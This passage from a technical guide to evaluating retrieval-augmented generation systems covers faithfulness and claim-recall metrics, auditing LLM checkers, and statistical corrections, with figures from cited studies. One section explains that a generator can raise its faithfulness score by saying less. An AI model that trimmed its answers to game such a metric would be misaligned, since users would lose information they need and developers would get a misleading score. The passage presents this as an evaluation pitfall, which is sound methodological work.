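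| High | Low | High | k is too small, or the chunks repeat the same facts | The reference answer contains facts that the corpus lacks | Search the corpus for the missing claims |
| High | Low | Low | The retriever fails, and the generator repeats irrelevant text or says little | The reference answers are wrong or outdated | Read the questions and chunks without the reference answers |
| Low | High | High | The generator adds facts from memory or misreads the text | The extractor drops hedges, or the checker rejects sound paraphrases | Read the rejected claims beside the chunks |
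| Low | High | Low | Irrelevant text distracts the generator | The reference answer is very short, and the extractor garbles the answer's claims | Rerun the generator with only the relevant chunks |
| Low | Low | High | Evidence is missing, and the generator fills the gap from memory | The checker is too strict, but long reference answers keep precision up | Add the missing passages by hand and rerun the generator |
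| Low | Low | Low | The retriever fails, and the generator answers anyway | The checker rejects nearly everything, or its failed calls count as rejections | Give the checker claims copied from the chunks |

Three high scores can also come from a narrow set of test questions. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes a financial system with a context precision of 0.67 and a faithfulness of 1.0. The test questions all retrieve the same three of the corpus's 100 chunks, which leaves the other 97 untested. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring the share of chunks that the test set retrieves at least once, which requires no reference answers.

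When faithfulness is low, the rejected claims are worth reading, because a checker can get the score about right while rejecting the wrong claims. In a test of *ragR*, two people and GPT-4o-mini labeled 383 statements from answers about three source texts. The model agreed with the people on 90% to 93% of the statements, but nearly all were supported. Its kappa with them was only 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30 on the three texts, so it seldom rejected the statements they rejected. The two people had a kappa of 0.60 to 0.75 with each other.

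### Is low faithfulness the generator's fault?

A low faithfulness score means the generator wrote unsupported claims, but the generator may not be the part that needs repair. DeepEval's documentation attributes low scores to generation rather than retrieval, describing them as a sign of "unsupported claims (a prompt or model issue)", because faithfulness compares the answer with text that the retriever has already returned.

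Ru and colleagues' 2024 experiments directly test the rule. The researchers kept GPT-4 and its prompt the same and replaced BM25 with the vector retriever E5-Mistral. GPT-4's faithfulness rose from 87.9% to 92.9%. The same change raised the other three generators' faithfulness by 2.7 to 4.3 points.

The results by subject suggest that the extra evidence was responsible. The table shows GPT-4's results with BM25 and then with E5-Mistral.

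| Subject | Claim recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | 70.2% → 89.7% | 84.0% → 93.4% |
| Finance | 69.4% → 86.3% | 79.9% → 89.1% |
| Novels | 82.1% → 82.7% | 91.7% → 93.2% |
| AI research | 57.8% → 64.6% | 93.3% → 93.0% |

In the five subjects where claim recall rose by more than 13 points, faithfulness rose by 5.7 to 9.4 points. In the other five, claim recall rose by less than 7 points, and faithfulness changed by −0.3 to 4.0 points.

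Changing the prompt, which is the repair that DeepEval's rule suggests, had a smaller effect. When Ru and colleagues told the generators to stay faithful to the documents and use them as fully as possible, average faithfulness rose from 92.2% to 93.6%. GPT-4 improved, but Llama3-70B, which was already very faithful, did not. (These averages cover fewer systems and subjects than the main results, so the comparison is rough.)

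Retrieving more text had a similar effect to changing the retriever. When Ru and colleagues raised k from 5 to 20, claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6% and faithfulness from 88.1% to 92.2%. The generator may have relied less on memory because more of the evidence was in its prompt. Another possible explanation is that a longer text gives every claim more chances of support, even if the generator ignores the extra chunks. If each chunk has an independent 2% chance of happening to support a claim the generator added from memory, the claim passes 10% of the time with five chunks (1 − 0.98⁵) and 33% of the time with 20 (1 − 0.98²⁰). A checker that reads the chunks separately also has more chances to accept a claim by mistake.

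A developer can separate the effect of adding chunks from the effect of changing the answer by scoring the old answer against the new chunks. Suppose the generator writes 20 claims from five chunks, and those chunks support 17 of the claims, so faithfulness is 0.85. If the developer expands the set to 20 chunks and they support 18 of the same claims, the score rises to 0.90 without any change in the answer. If a new answer written from the 20 chunks scores 0.95, only the rise from 0.90 to 0.95 comes from the new answer.

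Retrieving more text doesn't always help. *RAGalyst* (2025), which tests RAG systems in specialised fields, varied the number of chunks from one to ten with the small model Gemma3-4B. Faithfulness tended to fall slightly as chunks were added, and answers were usually most correct with three to five. In *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026), which also used a small model as the generator and changed only k, the number of chunks retrieved, faithfulness was fairly stable until k exceeded ten, then dropped. Irrelevant chunks may distract small models more easily than GPT-4 or Llama3-70B. If so, both the retriever and the generator contribute to the problem, and either a smaller k or a better generator might fix it.

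Levy and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01 between retrieval quality and faithfulness across their RAG configurations, which seems to contradict Ru and colleagues' results. But Levy and colleagues measured retrieval quality with NDCG@10, which rewards a retriever for ranking documents from a fixed list of relevant ones near the top. A generator can write a faithful answer from documents outside that list, and a faithful answer can also be wrong.

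The results still don't support DeepEval's rule. How the system rephrased or split up the question before searching, which changes what the retriever finds, was one of the two choices most strongly associated with faithfulness. It alone was associated with about 22% of the variation. The choice of embedding model (the model that turns text into vectors) mattered most for retrieval quality but was associated with less than 2% of the variation in faithfulness. A developer who looked only at NDCG@10 could therefore miss a retrieval change that affects faithfulness.

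Evidence can also disappear between the retriever and the generator. In one of Levy and colleagues' examples, a step meant to improve the retrieved context removed 14 of 15 chunks. If a system has such a step, the checker should compare the answer with the text that reached the generator, and the developer should compute claim recall before and after the step. Otherwise the generator will seem to have failed to use evidence that the step had removed.

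Some evidence is lost before retrieval. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) split documents into chunks and discarded very short ones. At a chunk size of 80, this made 23 of 500 questions unanswerable. Claim recall falls in such cases, although no retriever could have found the answer.

The most direct way to find the faulty part is to give the generator the correct evidence by hand. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,099 questions about the writings of five Chinese authors, though it scored the answers for correctness, not faithfulness. With ordinary chunk retrieval, answers averaged 59.9 out of 100. With the annotated evidence, the same generator averaged 77.4. Better evidence recovered 17.5 of the 40.1 missing points, and the other 22.6 remained even with perfect retrieval.

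The worst answers were more clearly a retrieval problem. Of the answers that scored below 33 with ordinary retrieval, 86% came from questions for which the retriever had found less than half of the evidence. A developer can repeat this test with faithfulness as the score to see how much of a low score would remain with a perfect retriever.

### Why context precision can mislead

A higher context precision doesn't always mean better retrieval. If the corpus has only four relevant chunks for a question, the highest possible score is 0.8 when k is 5 and 0.2 when k is 20. In Ru and colleagues' experiments, context precision fell as k rose, while the answers' average F1 against the reference answers rose from 51.7 to 53.4. Larger chunks raised context precision.

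Wu and colleagues found a larger effect. When they raised k from 5 to 15, the share of retrieved passages that supported the required evidence fell from 20.8% to 9.9%. But the share of the required evidence that the retriever found rose from 67.2% to 76.7%, and answer correctness rose from 54.8 to 61.4. A developer who tuned this system for precision would therefore have chosen k = 5, the setting with lower answer correctness.

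Duplicated text can raise context precision without adding information. In the library example, replacing d2 and d4 with second copies of d1 and d3 would raise context precision from 0.5 to 1.0, but the generator would lose the evidence for the weekday rule.

Overlapping chunks cause a mild form of this problem. Developers often let neighbouring chunks share some text so that a fact at the boundary isn't cut in half. When Ru and colleagues increased the overlap, context precision rose from 69.3% to 71.1%, but claim recall rose only from 77.8% to 78.1%. They explain that the retriever was returning more chunks with the same useful passage.

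Context precision is also hard to compare across subjects. With BM25, Ru and colleagues measured a context precision of 72.5% on questions about AI research and 42.6% on questions about novels. Claim recall was lower on AI research than on novels, at 57.8% and 82.1%, and so was GPT-4's answer recall, at 30.0% and 56.2%. The reference answers about AI research were probably much longer. A long list of reference claims gives each chunk more chances to count as relevant, but it is harder to cover completely.

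Relevant chunks can contain misleading statements too. Suppose d3 in the library example gave the correct loan period but an old late fee of £2. The chunk would still count as relevant because of the loan period, and an answer that repeated the old fee would be faithful. Only claim recall would fall, from 0.8 to 0.6, because no chunk would support the correct fee.

Ru and colleagues' results suggest that generators pick up most of their unwanted claims from relevant chunks. With BM25, 26.2% of the claims in GPT-4's answers were in a relevant chunk but not in the reference answer, compared with 4.1% for irrelevant chunks, although the two kinds of chunk were about equally common. They conclude that generators tend to rely on a relevant chunk as a whole. Many of these claims may be true, but high context precision does not protect against the false ones.

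Low precision does more harm to some generators than to others. With the generator GLM-5.1, Wu and colleagues got their best answers from HippoRAG2, a graph-based retrieval system, although only 2.1% of what it returned was supporting evidence. They also tested GPT-4.1-mini on questions whose evidence came from at least three documents. Two retrieval systems found almost the same share of the evidence, 70.6% and 70.4%, but the generator's correctness score was 68.1 with the system that had 13.9% precision and 56.7 with the one that had 5.2%. Context precision is therefore most useful for comparing retrievers with similar claim recall, the same k and the same chunk size.

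### How saying little raises faithfulness

An answer doesn't lose faithfulness points for leaving things out. In the library example, the chatbot's answer contained six claims and scored 0.67. If the chatbot had replied only "You need a library card", it would have scored 1.0, but its answer recall would have fallen from 3/5 to 1/5.

A generator can raise its expected faithfulness by dropping any claim that is less likely to be supported than the average claim in its answer. Suppose an answer has five claims that are each 95% likely to be supported and five that are each 70% likely. Its expected faithfulness is 0.825, and it contains 8.25 supported claims on average. Dropping the five less likely claims raises expected faithfulness to 0.95 but leaves only 4.75 supported claims on average. Tuning a prompt for faithfulness alone may produce shorter answers like this.

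Santillana measured how much this matters, using Formula 1 races because the relevant facts can be listed in full. A program used fixed rules to turn timing data from 157 races into 7,253 test items, each about a decision or a whole race. For a question about tyre strategy, the list contains the number of pit stops, the lap of each, the tyre changes and the finishing position. Six leading models explained a sample of these decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, with the race data in the prompt. A GPT-5 model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program compared them with the data.

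No retriever was involved, so the differences come from the generators. Santillana's "recall" is therefore answer recall, not claim recall.

| Model | Faithfulness | Answer recall | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
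| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Ranking the models by F1 instead of faithfulness moves grok-4.3 from first to last and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from last to first. The drop for grok-4.3 is less striking than it sounds, because it leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.001 on faithfulness. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more convincing, because it stated far more of the relevant facts than any other model and scored about seven points below the leader on faithfulness. It also had the lowest faithfulness and the highest F1 in Spanish.

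The English results were different. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest faithfulness there, and grok-4.3 had the highest F1, with an answer recall of 0.84. Terse answers therefore don't seem to be a fixed habit of grok-4.3. (A content filter blocked about a third of the English questions for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so their English scores cover fewer questions.)

Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts and five of the models. The model grok-4.3 was the most faithful in all three languages but never had the highest F1 score. It trailed the best score by 0.20 in English, 0.18 in Spanish and 0.12 in Portuguese. In the Formula 1 test, the most faithful model trailed by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.22 respectively. Santillana calls the effect milder for weather, but by this measure it was milder only in Portuguese.

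Santillana also tested whether five of the models would cover more facts if a prompt told them to state every fact they could support. In English, average answer recall instead fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and grok-4.3's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that the prompt was not to blame for low coverage, but it is strange that asking for more facts would remove two thirds of those grok-4.3 had covered. Failed extractions could produce the same pattern, since an answer with no extracted claims lowers recall but may leave pooled faithfulness unchanged. This happened in an earlier run, where failed calls counted as zero and briefly reversed a ranking. Someone should compare the raw answers with the extracted claims before relying on the prompt result.

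Changing the extractor made little difference to the ranking. A simple pattern-matching program, used only on the English answers, ranked the models almost as the GPT-5 extractor did (a rank correlation of 0.80). DeepSeek-V3.2, used on all three languages, produced the same ranking as GPT-5 (1.00). Agreement on individual answers was weaker, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.82 respectively. The pattern-matching comparison covers faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether the answer recall scores are reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's English faithfulness is 0.90 in the extractor comparison but 0.82 in the main results, and this discrepancy needs explaining.

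The list of facts is complete only for the kinds of fact that the program covers. One model named a driver's teammate and described the effect on the championship, although neither was in the data. It still got a perfect faithfulness score because the extractor had no category for such claims. Nobody has compared the scores with human judgments. Most RAG developers couldn't make a complete list of relevant facts for their own subject, so they have to use the claims in a reference answer, which may be incomplete.

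### Do people prefer answers with higher scores?

Ru and colleagues compared their scores with human judgments of 280 pairs of answers, one for each combination of ten subjects and 28 pairs of systems. Two annotators rated each pair on a five-point scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". The difference in F1 between the two answers correlated at 0.62 with the annotators' overall preference, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.70 between the two annotators.

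Faithfulness did much worse, with a correlation with overall preference of 0.08 for Ragas faithfulness and 0.19 for a similar score from the tool TruLens. Annotators judged correctness and completeness, and a faithful answer can be incorrect or incomplete. Claim recall couldn't have predicted the preferences in 12 of the 28 pairs of systems, because both systems in each of those pairs used the same retriever and so had the same claim recall.

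The 0.62 may be somewhat too high. To make the task easier, Ru and colleagues showed the annotators critiques in which GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer. F1 uses the same reference answer, so the critiques may have moved the annotators' judgments closer to F1. They may also have made the annotators agree more with each other.

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) reports similar results for faithfulness from a smaller study. It tested a French telecommunications company's RAG system on 96 questions, and two employees rated the answers from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated only weakly with faithfulness scores but very strongly with RAGChecker's answer recall.

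Claim recall had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with the same ratings, although it doesn't use the generated answer. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone could explain this, and suggests that claim recall was partly measuring how easy the questions were. A score that measured only difficulty would correlate with the ratings, because easy questions tend to get good answers, but it would give every system the same result. Brabant tested only one system, so he couldn't separate retrieval quality from question difficulty. Ru and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two answers to the same question.

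The largest comparison, *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025), analysed about 5,100 contests from Search Arena, a website where users see two answers from search-based systems and vote for the better one. GPT-4.1 listed the facts that a good answer should contain and scored each answer by how many it included, which is a form of answer recall. This score agreed with users 54.7% of the time when they preferred the answer labelled A and 52.5% of the time when they preferred B. Scores could also tie, so random guessing would have agreed less than 50% of the time.

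When GPT-4.1 compared the two answers directly, its verdict matched the voters' about 66% of the time, more often than the fact-based score did, but it hardly ever gave a tie. In contests where both the voters and the method picked a winner, the fact-based score matched the voters' choice 70% of the time and GPT-4.1's direct verdict matched it 68% of the time. The fact-based score was about as good at picking the winner, and it also lists for the developer the facts that the losing answer left out.

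Some of the disagreements had little to do with missing facts. For a user who typed only "Potatoes", one answer covered history and nutritional value, and the other covered varieties and cooking methods. The first scored higher, but the user preferred the second. Either could have been a reasonable answer to such a vague query.

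## Auditing an evaluation and reporting its uncertainty

A checker's error rates vary with the questions, documents and generator, so a developer has to check part of the evaluation by hand to know how far off a score is. The reviewer has to read the text the claims were extracted from as well as relabel the claims, because the extracted claims alone don't show what the extractor missed.

### What to check, and in what order

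1. Sample whole answers at random. A reviewer lists the claims in each answer before looking at the extractor's list, notes which ones the extractor missed, and checks those against the chunks. This gives one omission rate for supported claims and another for unsupported ones.
2. Sample extracted claims, preferably one per answer. The reviewer records whether the answer really makes the claim, then labels it against the chunks that the checker read. Comparing these labels with the checker's gives sensitivity and specificity.
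3. Review the reference claims for a sample of questions, and correct any that are wrong, outdated or unnecessary.
4. Relabel a sample of the retrieval verdicts (claim found or missing, chunk relevant or irrelevant). Error rates on answer claims don't carry over to these.

The reviewer shouldn't see the checker's labels, since people tend to agree with a label they have already read. *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal answers, hid the judge's score and the system's name from its annotators. The annotators rated 20 items from each of six systems, and the paper reports the agreement for each system separately.

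The sample should also exclude any claims that the developer used to adjust the checker's prompt, because the checker will do better on those claims than on new ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even informal changes made after reading a few disagreements as cheating.

Reviewers make mistakes too, so the audit measures agreement with the reviewer rather than accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct the estimates for known human error rates if the reviewer and the checker err independently. Having a second person label part of the sample at least gives a rough idea of how common reviewer mistakes are.

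### Oversampling and reweighting

Unsupported claims are rare in a good system. If 95% of claims are supported, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten unsupported ones, which is too few to measure specificity. The developer can find more by oversampling the claims the checker rejected, but then has to weight each sampled claim by the number of claims it represents.

Suppose the checker accepts 1,740 of 2,000 claims, a measured faithfulness of 0.87, and a reviewer labels 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims.

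| Checker's label | Claims reviewed | Supported | Unsupported | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 of 1,740 | 98 | 2 | 17.4 |
| Rejected | 100 of 260 | 73 | 27 | 2.6 |

Without weights, sensitivity would be 98/171, or 0.57, and specificity would be 27/29, or 0.93. With weights, the supported claims add up to 98 × 17.4 + 73 × 2.6, or about 1,895. Sensitivity is then 1,705/1,895, or 0.90, and specificity is 70/105, or 0.67. Faithfulness also follows directly from the weighted total: 1,895/2,000, or 0.95.

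The direct estimate of faithfulness is much steadier than the specificity. If the reviewer had found one unsupported claim among the accepted ones, specificity would have been 0.80 and faithfulness 0.96. With three unsupported claims, specificity would have been 0.57 and faithfulness 0.94.

A scorer's F1 can depend heavily on the sample used to test it. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), an automatic scorer used to detect unsupported claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists had an F1 of 0.669 on a sample with many difficult cases and 0.916 on a balanced one. The difficult sample is useful for finding failures, but its F1 doesn't describe the scorer's usual performance.

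*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used disagreement between two models to choose claims for review. GPT-5.4 answered questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against European guidelines. Another model rechecked 300 of the claims GPT-4.1-mini had accepted and disputed 11. A doctor then reviewed all 11, plus 89 of the other 289 chosen at random, without seeing either model's verdict.

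| Accepted claims | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the second model | 11 | 3 | 27.3% | 3.7% |
| Not disputed | 89 | 2 | 2.2% | 96.3% |

The doctor found five errors in 100 claims, but disputed claims were heavily overrepresented in that sample. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's share of the 300 gives 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. According to the paper, the unweighted figure would be about three times too high, but by these numbers it is 1.6 times too high. The 3.2% isn't an error rate for faithfulness, because the doctor judged whether each claim was clinically correct and would have passed a true claim that the retrieved passages didn't support.

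The checker was wrong even more often about the claims it rejected. Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 by hand and found that 284 were hallucinations and 235 were checker errors. The rest were correct according to another source or followed a different version of the guideline.

### Correcting the score

An audit of an earlier version can also be used to correct a new score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let M be measured faithfulness, F true faithfulness, Se sensitivity and Sp specificity. Collecting the terms in F, the formula for measured faithfulness becomes:

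M = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × F

Solving for F gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

F = (M + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a reviewer labeled 200 claims from an earlier, less faithful version of the system and found 170 supported and 30 unsupported. The checker accepted 153 of the 170 and rejected 21 of the 30, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70. If the new version has a measured faithfulness of 0.87, the corrected score is (0.87 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.57/0.60, or 0.95.

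The standard error has to include the uncertainty in both error rates as well as in M. With n scored claims, m₁ supported audit claims and m₀ unsupported ones, Lee and colleagues' formula is:

standard error = √[M(1 − M)/n + (1 − F)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + F² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For 2,000 scored claims, the three terms under the root are 0.000057, 0.000018 and 0.000478, and the standard error is about 0.039 if all claims are independent. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.87 to the maximum of 1.00. Most of the uncertainty comes from the third term, which reflects the error in estimating sensitivity. Scoring a million more claims would lower the standard error only to 0.037, so the developer should spend any extra money on labels.

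### Prediction-powered inference and plain hand labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average error of the checker without separating sensitivity from specificity. Count each accepted or supported claim as 1 and every other claim as 0. Then:

F = M − average of (checker's label − reviewer's label) over the audit claims

This time the audit claims have to be a random sample from the system under test. Suppose the reviewer finds 190 of 200 claims supported and the checker accepts 174. The checker's rate is 0.08 lower than the reviewer's, so the corrected score is 0.87 + 0.08 = 0.95. Its standard error is 0.024, compared with 0.039 for Rogan–Gladen on the same audit.

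Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also compared the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, using human labels for a tenth of them. The 90% intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with prediction-powered inference and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is almost useless for a score between 0 and 1. The judges were poor (their sensitivity and specificity summed to only 1.14 to 1.46), and the gap would be smaller with a better judge.

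But the developer in this example could also ignore the checker and use the reviewer's labels alone. The reviewer found 190 of 200 claims supported, a proportion of 0.95 with a standard error of only 0.015. The next table compares ways of using 200 hand labels when F is 0.95, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.70.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.039 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.024 |
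| Hand labels alone, random sample | 0.015 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.014 |
| Hand labels alone, half from rejected claims, reweighted | 0.013 |

The tuned version multiplies the checker's contribution by a weight, which is close to 0 when the checker is poor. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found the same pattern when comparing model judges with workers' ratings of AI in their occupations. When the judges correlated weakly with the workers, the untuned method was up to 1.8 times as noisy as the human labels alone, and the tuned method improved on those labels little or not at all.

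Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its labels and human ones is at least 0.2, and preferably 0.4. Here it is about 0.15. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a checker whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 would do better than hand labels as long as F is between about 0.06 and 0.94. If both rates are below about 0.85, the Rogan–Gladen estimate never does better than hand labels, however many claims the checker scores. For a very faithful system, then, the checker may be more useful for choosing which claims to review than for estimating the score.

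Both corrections estimate the faithfulness of the extracted claims only, so neither accounts for claims that the extractor missed. Suppose the audit of whole answers shows that the extractor missed 5% of the supported claims and 40% of the unsupported ones. The corrected ratio of supported to unsupported claims is 19 to 1. Allowing for the omissions reduces it to 19 × 0.60/0.95, or 12 to 1, which lowers faithfulness from 0.95 to 0.92.

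### One audit for several systems

Labeling claims from every system is expensive, so evaluators may want to reuse one system's audit for the others. Doing this with the Rogan–Gladen correction requires the checker to have the same sensitivity and specificity on every system, though the systems can still differ in faithfulness. Prediction-powered inference requires the checker's average error to be the same, and that error usually changes with faithfulness even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

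In the audit of the earlier version, the checker accepted 162 of 200 claims and the reviewer accepted 170, so the checker's score was 0.04 lower than the reviewer's. Adding 0.04 to the new version's score of 0.87 gives 0.91, which is below the true value of 0.95. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 0.95 because the checker's error rates hadn't changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations where only the share of correct answers differed between the audit and the test.

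But the checker's error rates often change from one system to another. Take the earlier example of system A, which rewords its sources, and system B, which copies from them. A is more faithful (0.85 against 0.80) but has the lower measured score (0.75 against 0.80). Correcting both scores with a shared audit's average sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80 gives 0.79 for A and 0.86 for B. The correction widens the less faithful system's lead from five points to seven.

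Fiedler (2026) found a real case of this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on exam questions, with Mistral Large as one of the judges.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared audit | −33.0 | −8.9 |
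| Prediction-powered inference, separate audits | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the uncorrected result ranked the two models in the wrong order, and the shared correction made the error much larger, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity plus specificity was 1.09 for Gemma 3, compared with 1.38 for Qwen 2.5. Prediction-powered inference gave the correct order but overestimated the lead. In mathematics, the shared correction also produced a clear lead for Qwen 2.5, although the models were almost tied. Comparing the judge's error rates for the two models in mathematics would have given no clear warning, because the interval for the difference included zero.

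Crayton found similar variation between prompts. In the balanced audit, the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts, which the overall F1 of 0.916 concealed. With only 48 responses per prompt, these differences could still be due to chance. A larger audit of 300 matched cases is better evidence. The scorer reported that one prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt, but the reference rater put the increase at 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. (The reference rater was another language model, so this doesn't establish which was right.)

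Correcting each prompt separately didn't solve the problem either. For another pair of prompts, it gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton considers this estimate too uncertain to use.

The safest design is to label claims from every system on the same questions. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system for prediction-powered inference, and the accompanying software, evalstats, does not report results with fewer than 15. But for a system with a faithfulness of 0.95, 30 random claims would include only one or two unsupported ones, which is far too few to estimate specificity.

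### When the correction breaks down

If an audit contains only three unsupported claims, the estimate of specificity can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With a measured score of 0.87 and a sensitivity of 0.90, the corrected score is 0.87 for a specificity of 1/3, 0.95 for 2/3 and 0.97 for 1. A specificity of 0 gives an impossible score of 1.30.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) had four models recommend films and a judge model decide whether each title was in a catalog. The raw rates of titles outside the catalog were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four rates fell below zero, which is impossible. Ravikumar attributes this to the audit, which had only three labels for titles outside the catalog, and keeps the raw rates as the main result.

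The study's error counts imply that the judge got all three of those titles right but wrongly rejected one of the 40 that were in the catalog. The correction therefore assumes that 2.5% of valid titles are wrongly rejected, so any raw rate below 2.5% becomes negative. Three labels are too few for a reliable estimate of specificity, but the negative rates here came from the one mistake on a valid title. For faithfulness, the equivalent warning sign is a measured score above the estimated sensitivity, which makes the corrected score exceed 1.

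The Rogan–Gladen correction also cannot recover the defect rate if the judge accepts everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the judge reported no defects. The correction estimated a defect rate of zero or less, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

### Claims from one answer aren't independent

If the retriever finds nothing useful for a question, most of the claims in that answer may be unsupported. Ten claims from one answer therefore carry less information than ten claims from ten answers. When every answer has c claims and the correlation between labels within an answer is ρ:

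effective number of claims = n ÷ [1 + (c − 1) × ρ]

With 2,000 claims, ten per answer, and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer, the effective sample size is 2,000/2.8, or about 714. The standard error of the measured score rises from 0.0075 to 0.0126.

For the Rogan–Gladen score in the example, the standard error rises from 0.039 to 0.043 if each of the 200 audit claims comes from a different answer. If the reviewer had labeled all ten claims in 20 answers, and the checker's errors were correlated to the same degree, the standard error would be about 0.066. The second step of the audit should therefore take one claim per answer where possible.

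Real answers differ in length, and the correlation is rarely known, so resampling by question (a bootstrap) is usually easier than the formula:

1. From the 200 questions in the test set, draw 200 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims and labels that belong to each drawn question, and calculate the score.
3. Resample the audit questions in the same way, recalculate sensitivity and specificity, and correct the score.
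4. Repeat about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

If the audit uses questions from the test set, its labels should stay with their questions in the first draw.

Bootstrap resampling works badly on small test sets. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case with fewer than 100 items. In one example with 20 items, a common type of bootstrap interval contained the true difference between two prompts 88% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Evalstats uses other formulas for small samples.

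### Comparing two systems

Two systems that answer the same questions tend to do poorly on the same ones. A paired comparison accounts for this by calculating the difference between the systems' scores on each question and averaging the differences. When resampling, the developer draws questions and keeps both systems' results for each one drawn.

Suppose two systems' faithfulness scores each have a standard deviation of 0.20 across the same 200 questions, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6. The standard error of the difference between their means is 0.020 if the scores are treated as independent, but 0.013 if they are paired by question. Pairing therefore raises a lead of 0.03 from 1.5 standard errors to 2.4.

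Pairing removes noise from the questions but doesn't remove a checker's bias towards one system, and high agreement with people doesn't rule out such a bias. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human labels, which many researchers would accept as excellent. Tests on its uncorrected scores still found a difference between identical systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

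### Quick tests

Before paying for an audit, a developer can run six cheap tests whose results should follow from the definitions.

| Test | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Check the answers against an empty text | Faithfulness near 0 | The checker uses outside knowledge, or the tool accepts any claim that the text doesn't contradict |
| Swap in chunks from another question | Faithfulness near 0, apart from claims that those chunks happen to support | The checker accepts text on the right subject |
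| Submit the reference answer as the generated answer | Answer recall of 1, and faithfulness equal to claim recall | The extractor or checker treats the same text differently in its two roles |
| Add a false claim to an answer with 8 of 10 claims supported | Faithfulness falls from 0.80 to 0.73 | At 0.80 the extractor missed the claim, and at 0.82 the checker accepted it |
| Use a second extractor | Similar scores and the same ranking of systems | The result depends on how the extractor splits answers |
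| Run the checker again on the same claims and chunks | The same labels | Some labels are partly random |

Ji and colleagues use the empty-text test to calculate their self-knowledge score. Chunks on a completely different subject make the second test too easy. *LatentAudit* (2026) replaced the evidence with passages on a similar topic from the wrong source. It also made versions with contradictory evidence and with evidence that supported only part of the answer.

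*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing a judge on matched cases that differ by one violation. In the library example, one answer would give the correct loan period of seven days and the other would contain the planted error, nine days. If a checker rejects both claims, its rejection of the nine-day claim doesn't show that it detected the error.

A second extractor may well produce quite a different number of claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22.4 claims per article, while five other models extracted between 14 and 16. The difference in counts doesn't matter much if the scores and the ranking stay about the same with either extractor.

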